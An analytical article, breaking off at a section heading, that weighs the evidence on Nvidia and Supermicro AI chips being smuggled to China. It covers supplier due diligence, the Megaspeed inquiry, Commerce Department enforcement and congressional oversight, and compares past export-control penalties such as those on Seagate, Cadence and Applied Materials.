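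Nvidia can investigate its customers more thoroughly when it chooses to. In 2026 it cut its list of approved customers in Asia by more than half, after sending field inspectors and telephoning companies to check that they were genuine, according to the Financial Times as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. The companies it dropped weren't necessarily smugglers, since some may have failed to produce paperwork or decided that the inspections weren't worth the trouble. Still, Nvidia could have made those telephone calls in 2023.

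Nvidia had earlier asked Dell and Supermicro, at the Commerce Department's request, to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had so far escaped detection. Five interviews can't establish how often smugglers evade the checks, and smugglers who had been caught would have been less likely to say so. But the interviews do show that some smugglers were not very worried about the inspections.

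### Evidence the government keeps to itself

Governments have ways of locating chips that suppliers don't. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that US authorities secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. An Nvidia spokesperson replied, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." This doesn't contradict the Reuters report, which attributed the trackers to the government.

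If the report is right, an investigator could track a server to China while the supplier's records still listed it in Malaysia. The investigator would also have good reason not to tell the supplier. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case accuse two of the company's own people of helping the smugglers, so alerting the sales department could have ruined the investigation.

The public record can therefore lag well behind what prosecutors know. On 1 December 2026 Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) classed the Megaspeed allegations as "Reported", noting that most of the account came from unnamed officials and that there were no public charges. A week later prosecutors announced charges, which Farrell (2026) covered under the headline *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*.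 The charges aren't proven and Megaspeed isn't a defendant, but prosecutors evidently had more information on 1 December than the public did.

Secret evidence can explain why a supplier lacked proof of diversion, but it explains a lack of suspicion less well, because outsiders have found signs of diversion without access to such evidence. C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes to Chinese users. Suppliers also learn something from government requests. When the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, Nvidia learned that the department was concerned about that customer, even if it didn't learn why.

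### What does a supplier gain by asking?

A supplier that asks more questions can lose the sale. It can also learn something that makes further sales or repairs illegal, and it can then no longer say that it didn't know. The sums can be large even for Nvidia. According to the letter from Cotton's office, Megaspeed accounted for nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in one year.

Caro compares Nvidia with the merchants who sold picks and shovels in the gold rush and didn't need to know where their customers were digging. Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026) reports that a New York Times investigation found Nvidia had repeatedly overlooked signs that its chips were reaching China. The finding fits the incentive, although "overlooked" could mean anything from an honest mistake to a decision to ignore the signs.

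A reasonable objection is that Nvidia as a whole would have lost very little by refusing a doubtful buyer, because for much of this period demand for its advanced chips exceeded supply and it could have sold the same chips to someone else. The incentive to make the sale was probably stronger for the people who handled the account, because a regional sales manager does not benefit when the chips go to a customer on another continent.

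Nvidia's eventual block on Megaspeed may be weak evidence that it would give up revenue to avoid diversion. Huang testified that Megaspeed was a small customer by then, and according to the letter from Cotton's office, Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on smuggling in the summer of 2025. If so, the block cost Nvidia little. The shorter list of Asian customers is better evidence, since it presumably reduced sales, but Nvidia drew it up under pressure from Washington.

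### Do officials and legislators overstate?

At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Nobody has yet published evidence that he knew his assurances were false. Senator Tim Scott said that national security "was jeopardized", then promised a "quest for facts, not a witch hunt".

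Numbers can also grow as people repeat them. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to the Chinese military. But the figure covered all the chips that the Commerce Department had approved Nvidia and AMD to sell to China, whether or not they had been shipped.

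In a June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Warren cited an allegation by Culper Research that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026. Culper is a short seller, which makes money if a company's share price falls, so it has a reason to publish a high figure, though that doesn't make the figure wrong. If computing products brought in three-quarters of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue, 20% would be about $32 billion in one year. By comparison, Epoch AI's middle estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled over several years would be worth $23 billion even at $50,000 each. Culper's figure also includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may have been lawful, so it can't be used as an estimate of smuggling.

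A letter to the Commerce Department after the Supermicro indictment, also published by the Senate Banking Committee, makes a better argument. It says that if Nvidia could not stop customers elsewhere from diverting chips to China, it is "extremely implausible" that the company could enforce limits on chips sold directly there. "Extremely" is too strong, because a licence can give a supplier inspection rights that it lacks over an unknown reseller's customer. But the basic point is sound, and Nvidia would need to explain what it would do differently.

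Because some politicians have exaggerated, Nvidia can often rebut a particular accusation without addressing the evidence in the court cases. But exaggeration does not explain the guilty pleas in Texas and New York, or Huang's own admission that smuggling occurs.

### How much does a site visit prove?

Company and government accounts also differ because people mean different things when they say chips were "checked". The details of a check matter, as the arithmetic of a site visit shows.

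Suppose a supplier has a list of every chip it sold to a data centre, and a share *p* of them is missing. A chip picked at random from the list has a 1 − *p* chance of being there. If an inspector asks to see *n* chips picked this way, the chance that all of them are there, and the inspector notices nothing, is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The formula is approximate because the inspector won't pick the same chip twice, but this makes little difference at a large site.

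| Share missing | 20 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

If 5% of a site's chips were missing, 20 checks would fail to detect it more than a third of the time, but 60 would fail only about one time in twenty. At a site with 1,000 chips, 5% is 50 chips, the number Teter was asked about in his House interview.

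The checks have to be independent, and AI chips usually come eight to a server. If a server is there, all its chips probably are too, so an inspector who opens eight servers and counts 64 chips has made only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, the inspector has a 66% chance of noticing nothing. Treating the chips as 64 separate checks would wrongly put that chance at about 4%.

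A count without serial numbers is much weaker evidence than the table suggests. An operator that has sent 50 of its 1,000 chips to China can borrow 50 from a neighbour, or display replicas, and the total will still be 1,000. Inspecting a sample of the machines in the room can also miss the diversion, because the diverted machines aren't there. The inspector has to choose serial numbers from the supplier's list and ask to see those machines. Even then, a serial-number label is poor evidence, because prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants moved such labels onto dummy servers.

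An inspection announced in advance gives the operator time to prepare. Suppose 5% of the machines are normally missing, but with a week's notice the operator brings some back or relabels substitutes, so that only 1% appear missing on the day. An inspector who checks 60 machines then has a 55% chance of finding none missing, up from 5%. An operator with several data centres could also move the same machines from one to the next, unless inspectors visited all the sites at once.

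Nvidia's ability to detect missing chips at Megaspeed probably depended mainly on whether it had a complete list of the chips, including those from other sellers, and whether its staff could get to every machine on the list. The number of checks probably mattered less. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips (37%) had been missing, ten random checks from a complete list would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

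Bloomberg's figures suggest they could not always do so. More than half of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwells, but Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand of them, according to Crypto News Navigator. If "more than half" refers to chips, not dollars, at most 68,000 were older models, so the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia reportedly found in late 2025 must have included at least 18,000 Blackwells. Either Nvidia's staff saw many more Blackwells on other visits, or the company counted chips as "found" that its staff had not seen. Nvidia could clear this up by publishing how many serial numbers its staff read at each site.

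### Did suppliers choose not to know?

The most serious accusation is that suppliers avoided finding out about diversion. On 17 November 2026, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). They included McGuire and David Buckley, a former inspector general of the Central Intelligence Agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, organised the letter, which doesn't include proof of the accusation.

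To make the accusation stick against any supplier, a critic has to establish four things:

1. The supplier saw signs that a particular customer might be diverting chips.
2. It could have found out more at a reasonable cost.
3. It did not do so, and went on selling.
4. It held back because it preferred not to know, and not through carelessness or an honest belief that the customer was sound.

There is good evidence that Megaspeed showed warning signs. McGuire, citing The New York Times, writes that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang to a newly formed Singaporean one. Three weeks before that transfer, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules to cover companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it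 ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. It later imported hardware that cost about 140 times as much as those assets.

Each fact may have an innocent explanation. Companies reorganise lawfully when rules change, and Megaspeed did obtain billions of dollars in financing and a commitment from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. But the timing alone was reason to ask who owned the new Singaporean company, and Alibaba's role made the question more pressing. Asking would have cost almost nothing compared with the sales at stake.

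It is less clear that Nvidia failed to ask. Teter testified that its review had found no red flags, which suggests that the reviewers either didn't collect these facts or collected them and were satisfied. Nvidia also did more over time. It sent inspectors to Megaspeed and blocked the company when they could not finish, and a company determined to stay ignorant probably would not have sent them. The accusation is therefore much stronger for 2023 and 2024 than for late 2025, when the government was already asking questions and Nvidia had less to gain from avoiding the answers.

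The case is weakest on motive. A hurried employee filling in a form could explain everything published about the 2023 review. Nvidia's liability could depend on whether this was carelessness or deliberate avoidance.

The accusation fits other suppliers less well. Supermicro's compliance staff allegedly held shipments and asked for leases, which people avoiding the truth would not do, although whoever lifted those holds may have preferred not to know the answers. Authorities have so far concentrated on individuals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports that prosecutors were investigating employees and not Supermicro or Nvidia. The companies may still be liable, since an employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

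Huang replies that no company can police resale alone, which is clearly true as a general statement. Nvidia can't search a warehouse in Malaysia, demand a buyer's bank records or arrest a freight agent. Megaspeed apparently kept receiving chips after Nvidia refused to supply it. Even McGuire, who calls the affair a "massive compliance failure", thinks it shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies.

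But critics can accept that Nvidia could not have stopped all smuggling and still ask why it certified a particular company with almost no money four days after a change of owner. A supplier can follow up the warnings it has, even if it can't catch every liar. The Senate Banking Committee's letter to Commerce puts this narrower duty well when it says that Nvidia's due diligence "cannot be waived or outsourced".

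Banks have worked under a similar division of labour for decades. They can't stop money laundering alone, but US law requires them to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Bong Young-shik, a professor at Yonsei University in South Korea, said in November 2026 that US officials were discussing whether to make chip companies responsible for illegal exports under rules modelled on banking law, according to EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because a bank sees each transfer a customer makes through it, while a chip designer doesn't see a server leave a warehouse. But a supplier taking on a new customer can, like a bank, ask who owns the business and where its money comes from.

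Nvidia's file on the 2023 review would be the best evidence of whether the company chose not to know. If a reviewer noticed the change of ownership and recorded a sensible explanation, the accusation would be much weaker. If the file didn't mention the change, that would suggest carelessness. If someone had told the reviewer in writing not to pursue the change, Nvidia would find that very hard to explain.

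## How well has the Commerce Department investigated?

A supplier's claims about its checks are weak evidence until someone with legal powers examines its records. In the United States, that is mainly the job of BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Since November 2026, former officials, senators and the Treasury secretary have all questioned whether the department did it properly.

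### What BIS has to work with

BIS's fiscal 2025 budget of $191 million covered writing rules and deciding licence applications as well as enforcement. The administration asked for about $303 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress approved about $235 million. The approved budget is less than half the value of the servers that prosecutors say reached China within about three weeks in the Supermicro case.

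In 2024 BIS had roughly 150 criminal investigators, who dealt with every controlled product from machine tools to aircraft parts. Nvidia's trade compliance team alone has about 53 people. BIS also had about a dozen officers abroad. Only one covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, although most of the alleged smuggling routes run through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. In recent years BIS has carried out 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, worldwide and for all products. It has more money now and may have hired more staff, so the 2024 staff numbers could be too low.

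At two visits a week, the officer in Southeast Asia would make about 100 a year across a dozen countries. A good check of an AI data centre, with serial numbers chosen in advance and some machines switched on, could take several days. BIS could therefore inspect only a small fraction of the buyers that deserve a visit, and would have to rely on suppliers to tell it which ones to inspect.

David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2026 that the government was stepping up its work against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). He also said more funding was needed, according to Govly's summary of the hearing, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). The request seems justified, though agency heads nearly always ask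 for more money.

A staff shortage could explain why nobody noticed some of the diversion, but it less readily explains what allegedly happened to cases that agents had already opened.

### Did Nvidia's lawyer slow the Megaspeed inquiry?

On 9 November 2026, The New York Times reported that Commerce investigators were "deep into a monthslong investigation" of Megaspeed when their work "came to a sudden halt" in late 2025. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the story's opening, and its headline implies that Nvidia caused the halt, but the published details are less clear about the cause.

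According to Public Trust Tracker's summary of the newspaper's account, an unnamed Commerce official said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed BIS staff in August 2025. Teter told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet him and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told the staff to handle the case "strictly by the book". Unnamed sources said that later that year the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case.

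According to a separate report, which YAC News attributes to Yahoo Finance, investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, weeks after Teter had telephoned him. They were also told not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. Commerce has not said who gave the Nvidia instruction, under what authority, or whether either instruction affected the investigation.

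Because Teter gave a sworn account of his conversations with Kessler and the enforcement staff, it is well established that Nvidia contacted the department and that the staff refused to help. Nobody has yet confirmed under oath that the investigators received the two instructions or that Nvidia's call led to them.

The pause may have been routine, because criminal prosecutors often ask an agency to pause its work so that its interviews and letters don't alert suspects or produce conflicting statements. The case also continued after Commerce stopped, and prosecutors brought charges in December 2026 over servers allegedly meant for Megaspeed.

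The instruction about contact is harder to defend, if the report is accurate. Nvidia was an important witness because it held many of the sales records in the case. Agents would have needed a political appointee's approval to ask it for evidence, and Nvidia's lawyer had recently called that appointee. It makes sense to have one person handle communications when a company's lawyer is telephoning several officials, but that person could have been a senior investigator.

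The department says it has been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and acted "strictly by the book". A BIS spokesman added that enforcement was at an all-time high. Nvidia says Teter contacted officials to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. These statements are on the record, which is in their favour, but they are general denials. The department could answer the specific allegation by publishing the instruction or stating that none existed.

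According to Public Trust Tracker, the Singapore authorities have also complained that they received "limited information or assistance" after asking for American help in September 2025. By then the Justice Department was leading the US investigation, so Commerce may not have been responsible for the poor response.

### "Cases died inside Commerce"

The most serious allegations extend well beyond Megaspeed. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (16 November 2026) quotes former officials who described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

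On 3 December CBS News published a second story, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes it as reporting that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. According to the story, investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

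These accounts come from people who would know how the cases were going, apparently several of them. But former employees may have grievances, and an investigator whose case stalls can easily blame interference when a manager just thought the evidence was weak. It would help to know what the interference was, because an order to drop a particular case would be much worse than a slow approval process that delayed every case.

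The most useful detail in the CBS account is that investigators took cases to the FBI, because it can be checked. The FBI would normally record when it received a case and from whom. If those records show a sudden rise in referrals from Commerce in 2025, they would support the account independently of its unnamed source.

The table sorts the main points in dispute by the evidence behind them.

| Point | Evidence |
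|---|---|
| Teter contacted Kessler and enforcement staff about Megaspeed | Teter's sworn testimony |
| The staff declined to discuss the investigation | Teter's sworn testimony, and an unnamed official |
| The Justice Department took the lead on Megaspeed | Joint statement by the two departments |
| Justice asked Commerce to pause its own work | Unnamed sources |
| Investigators had to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler | Press report; Commerce has not said who gave the order |
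| Dozens of chip investigations stalled in 2025 | Unnamed insiders |
| Other departments wanted Megaspeed blacklisted months earlier | Public statement by the Treasury secretary |

### The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed

The last point in the table is the best-supported criticism of the department from outside Congress. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had for months backed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). "Commerce has the pen," he said. Asked about Lutnick's part, President Trump replied, "He might have delayed it." That remark adds little, because Trump sounded unsure and was defending Lutnick at the time. Bessent's statement deserves more weight because he named the departments and was criticising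 a colleague.

A listing would have warned every other seller, some of which reportedly went on supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped.

Investigators sometimes want to keep a suspect off a public list so that it doesn't learn of their interest. That reason would have been weak after the June 2025 end-use check. Prosecutors may still have wanted to watch who was supplying the company. If so, the Justice Department could say it asked for the delay, which would clear Lutnick of this criticism.

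Commerce also shares these listing decisions with the State, War and Energy departments and, in some cases, the Treasury. They sit on a committee that Commerce chairs, which can add a company by majority vote. If State and War both supported a listing, it would help to know whether anyone formally proposed one and how Commerce and Energy voted.

### What do the department's figures show?

The Commerce and Justice departments defended their record in their joint statement on Megaspeed (Department of Justice, 2026). They said that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under President Trump, and that Commerce's penalties had risen eighteen-fold "over the Biden administration".

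Charges are public, so the number of defendants is easy to verify. It shows that the government has not ignored chip smuggling, but it doesn't refute the CBS account, because dozens of cases could have stalled while six went to court. Some of the six may even have succeeded because investigators took them outside Commerce, since Justice Department prosecutors bring the charges and the FBI can build a case for them. Judging Commerce would require knowing how many investigations it opened, how many it closed without action, and why.

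The claim about penalties is much harder to assess. It covers all export-control cases and doesn't separate out those involving AI chips. The departments gave no sums, no list of cases and no period for either side of the comparison. "Over the Biden administration" could mean the total for four years, an annual average or the average size of a penalty.

In April 2023, under President Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million. If the eighteen-fold rise compares totals, Commerce must have imposed at least 18 × $300 million, or $5.4 billion, since January 2025. If it compares annual averages, the Seagate fine alone adds $75 million a year to the Biden figure, so penalties would now have to be at least $1.35 billion a year. Either sum would be extraordinary for an agency whose best-known settlement of 2025 was part of a $140 million package. The department may have left Seagate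 out, or compared something other than totals or averages. Until it publishes the calculation, the figure is not good evidence that enforcement has increased.

Even a real rise in penalties wouldn't rule out the problems that the former officials describe. Companies often settle over sales they made years earlier, so a large fine in 2026 may reflect investigative work from 2022. Fines also fall mostly on established companies, because the shell companies that buy servers for smugglers usually can't pay them.

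### How Nvidia helped settle the H200 conditions

The best evidence about BIS's relationship with Nvidia concerns sales that the government allowed. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for H200 sales to China case by case. Under the new rule, China could receive no more than half the volume of chips sold to American customers, and Nvidia had to certify that the United States had enough H200s. Chinese buyers had to show "sufficient security procedures" and could not use the chips for military purposes, as BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports.

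Teter testified that Kessler sent him draft national security conditions for the licences in early 2026. To help Kessler, Teter sent the draft to prospective Chinese customers, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and asked whether they could comply, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). The customers raised concerns and proposed edits, which Teter combined and relayed to US officials. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says Teter also joined a call between government agencies, at Kessler's request, to explain the customers' position.

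In its headline for this episode, the committee claims that "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write" the conditions, which goes further than the testimony. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but proposed edits are not always accepted, and nobody has published the drafts that would show which ones were.

There is also a sensible case for asking. A condition that no customer can meet amounts to a ban, so if the government wanted to allow some sales, it needed to know what a cloud company could do. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and BIS is taking public comments on its November 2026 rule for the same reason.

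The H200 consultation was different because it took place in private and went through the seller. Of those involved, only the officials had an interest in strict conditions. Nvidia wanted the sales, so it had reason to present the customers' objections as strongly as possible. The officials on the call apparently had no other source for what the customers would accept. The customers also learned in advance which safeguards the government was considering and could object to the ones they would find most burdensome.

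Representative Ro Khanna asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some screening requirements only to purchases of $1 billion or more. According to Evans, Teter couldn't recall the final threshold but said that more detailed checks on smaller users might cause cloud companies to reject the terms. He may well have been right, but at $50,000 a chip, a customer could buy nearly 20,000 chips before reaching $1 billion, and the Texas smuggling case involved fewer than 2,000.

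The Chinese companies asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix, the two suspected smuggling fronts, as intermediaries. When lawmakers raised the suspicions, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion inside China mattered, according to the committee. It matters because the licences cover only particular customers.

BIS appears to depend on Nvidia after the sale as well. American officials have little freedom to inspect sites in China, so the company is the obvious source of information about whether buyers keep to their terms. Teter said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on the H200s it had delivered. He had started none himself and couldn't remember whether the licences required them. He said Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, is not well suited to chips of that generation. He also said Nvidia shipped relatively few H200s before deliveries stopped. The lack of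 checks may therefore have done little harm so far, but it would have mattered much more if Nvidia had delivered most of the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for it and AMD.

None of this shows that Kessler did anything improper. A small agency trying to license a complicated product quickly will naturally turn to the company that makes it. But Nvidia was also a source of evidence in the Megaspeed investigation, and it had not told the government that it had blocked Megaspeed.

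Kessler may also have pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Their account is weaker evidence than Teter's testimony but is consistent with it.

### Who is overseeing the department?

Members of Congress were asking questions well before the scandal. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department in an October 2025 letter to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to American chip companies (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). The department had already opened its investigation in 2024. In December 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, requested a briefing on the decision to allow H200 sales (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*).

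In November 2026 the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with officials influenced the Megaspeed investigation. As the minority party, the Democrats could request documents but had little power to compel anyone to produce them.

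Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and then withdrew. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called this "troubling and potentially telling", said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to testify, and ordered the department to preserve documents about Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). On 2 December the committee announced a sworn, transcribed interview for 17 December instead (Stanciuc, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*, 2026). After complaints about the closed-door format, Lutnick agreed to testify in public on the same date (Faisal, *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). The department said that "the American people will get the answers they deserve".

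The preservation order may be more valuable than the hearing. Lutnick can say he doesn't remember a particular case, as Jensen Huang did about Megaspeed, but emails would show who told investigators to clear contact with Nvidia and when the Justice Department asked for a pause. So far Congress has published much more about Nvidia than about its regulator. The House committees released Huang's transcript three days after his interview and Teter's after five. They have released no comparable interview with Kessler, although he took part in several of the conversations Teter described.

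Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 6 December that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the department (Mollman 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*). Other lawmakers have suggested taking away Lutnick's authority over export controls, withholding money from his department or removing him from office. A White House official said the president had complete confidence in him. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and will be able to issue their own subpoenas.

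Withholding money would be counterproductive if it cut BIS's budget, because it would hurt the investigators who say they were not allowed to finish their cases. Moving export controls to another department would address interference by Lutnick, if the allegations are true. But the new department would still have only one officer for every few countries and would still have to ask Nvidia who its customers were.

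## What happens to a supplier whose products are diverted?

No large supplier is publicly known to have paid a penalty over diverted AI hardware. So far prosecutors have mostly charged the people they accuse of moving the chips, along with a few small companies. Several bodies can penalize a large supplier, and investors and directors can act without waiting for them.

| Measure | Who can use it | What they must show | Use against AI hardware suppliers |
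|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | BIS | A violation, often without any intent | None known; Reuters reported an investigation of TSMC |
| Criminal prosecution | Justice Department | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Small companies only, such as Hao Global in Texas |
| Denial of export privileges | BIS | A violation, a conviction or an imminent violation | No large supplier known |
| Securities enforcement | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Misleading statements or inadequate controls | Press reports of an inquiry into Nvidia |
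| Shareholder suit | Shareholders | Usually a breach of duty by directors or officers | At least two suits over Nvidia, both undecided |
| Internal investigation, dismissal | The board | Nothing that a court must accept first | Nvidia and Supermicro |

### The ceiling on civil penalties

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation every January. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without price data for October 2025, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains.

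The fixed sum exceeds twice the transaction's value only when the transaction is worth less than $187,237. The two H200 chips that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought for about $123,000 would fall below that threshold. An eight-chip AI server usually costs more than the threshold, so the ceiling in server cases is nearly always twice the transaction's value.

Prosecutors say $510 million of servers reached China in the Supermicro case. The maximum penalty would be twice that value, or $1.02 billion, if each shipment counted as one violation and BIS could hold Supermicro responsible for all of them. That would be harder if Supermicro's own deliveries to the Southeast Asian buyer needed no licence. BIS has brought no such case.

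BIS's enforcement work produced a total of $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties in fiscal 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). A penalty of $1.02 billion would be more than five times that total. It would equal about 17 days of Supermicro's sales at the rate of the year to June 2025, or roughly 19 hours of Nvidia's revenue, which was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

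David Peters, the head of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared the fixed sum with the $1.2 million per violation available under the law on military exports. Raising the fixed sum to that level would make little difference for AI hardware, because the penalty can already reach twice the value of an order, which is more than $1.2 million for any order above $600,000, or about two servers.

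The chance of paying any penalty matters more. Suppose a chip designer keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales as profit and would pay a two-dollar penalty if BIS caught it. It would expect to lose money on an unlawful sale only if it thought the chance of a penalty was above 35%. For a server maker that keeps 10 cents, the figure is 5%. The same maximum penalty therefore deters server makers much more than chip designers, although both also risk their reputations.

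### Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials

BIS has obtained large sums from technology companies, though not over AI servers. In August 2020 it extended its controls to certain foreign-made products destined for the Chinese company Huawei. The next month Seagate, which makes hard disk drives, announced that it would keep doing business with Huawei. According to the trade newsletter WTTL, Seagate's two competitors stopped, so Seagate became Huawei's only source of hard drives and then signed a three-year cooperation agreement with the company. Compliance Week reports that Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth over $1.1 billion, by September 2021.

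Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for supplying hard drives to Huawei. BIS estimated that this was more than double Seagate's profits from the sales (Arnold & Porter, 2023). Seagate admitted the charges but said it had believed at the time that it was complying (WorldECR, 2023). AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reports that the company is paying $15 million a quarter over five years.

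Lawyers saw the July 2025 settlement by Cadence, a chip-design software company, as a sign that BIS would rely more on what exporters had "reason to know". Cadence sold $45.3 million of technology and services to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021, according to the research company Kharon. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015 and bought through a customer called CSCC. Tech Edition (2025) reported that some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary allegedly knew CSCC's real identity and continued doing business with it. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) lists at least 59 exports up to September 2020.

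Cadence agreed to plead guilty. Its criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million and its civil penalty to more than $95 million, according to RCR Wireless' *Cadence hit with $140.6 million in fines for tech export violations*. The Department of Justice explained that each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the net total was $140.6 million rather than the full $213 million.

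Applied Materials makes the machines that chip factories use. After the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC went on the Entity List in 2020, Applied shipped ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its subsidiary in South Korea for assembly and then to SMIC without a licence. The law firm Fenwick's note *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports 56 such re-exports, worth about $126 million. BIS (2026) set the penalty at twice that value, the most the statute allows.

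Applied's trade staff had concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and that they therefore no longer counted as American. Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, reports that BIS rejected this reasoning because the test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules and said that the Justice Department and the SEC had closed their investigations without action.

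| Company | Sales at issue | Amount paid | Paid as a share of sales | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% | Three audits; suspended denial order |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45.3 million to the university | $140.6 million, civil and criminal | About 310% | Guilty plea; three years' probation |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | About $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% | Two audits; suspended denial order |

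Seagate sold almost nine times as much as Applied but paid only a little more in penalties. One likely reason is that BIS revised its guidelines in 2024 to link penalties more directly to transaction value. Even so, most companies that settle still pay less than the maximum, according to Mondaq. The penalty on the $510 million of servers would be about $139 million at Seagate's ratio of penalty to sales, and the full $1.02 billion at Applied's. The settled cases are therefore a poor guide to what a server maker would pay, even if BIS could prove a violation.

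The audits deserve some scepticism. Seagate agreed to three and had to use an outside consultant for one, but it could choose the consultant. Fenwick describes Applied's two as internal. Neither arrangement amounts to a government-appointed monitor, an outsider with a continuing right to examine the company. Since prosecutors say that a defendant in the Supermicro case arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a settlement with a server maker ought to give BIS a say in choosing the auditor. According to BIS, the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at Applied.

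### Why the AI server cases are harder

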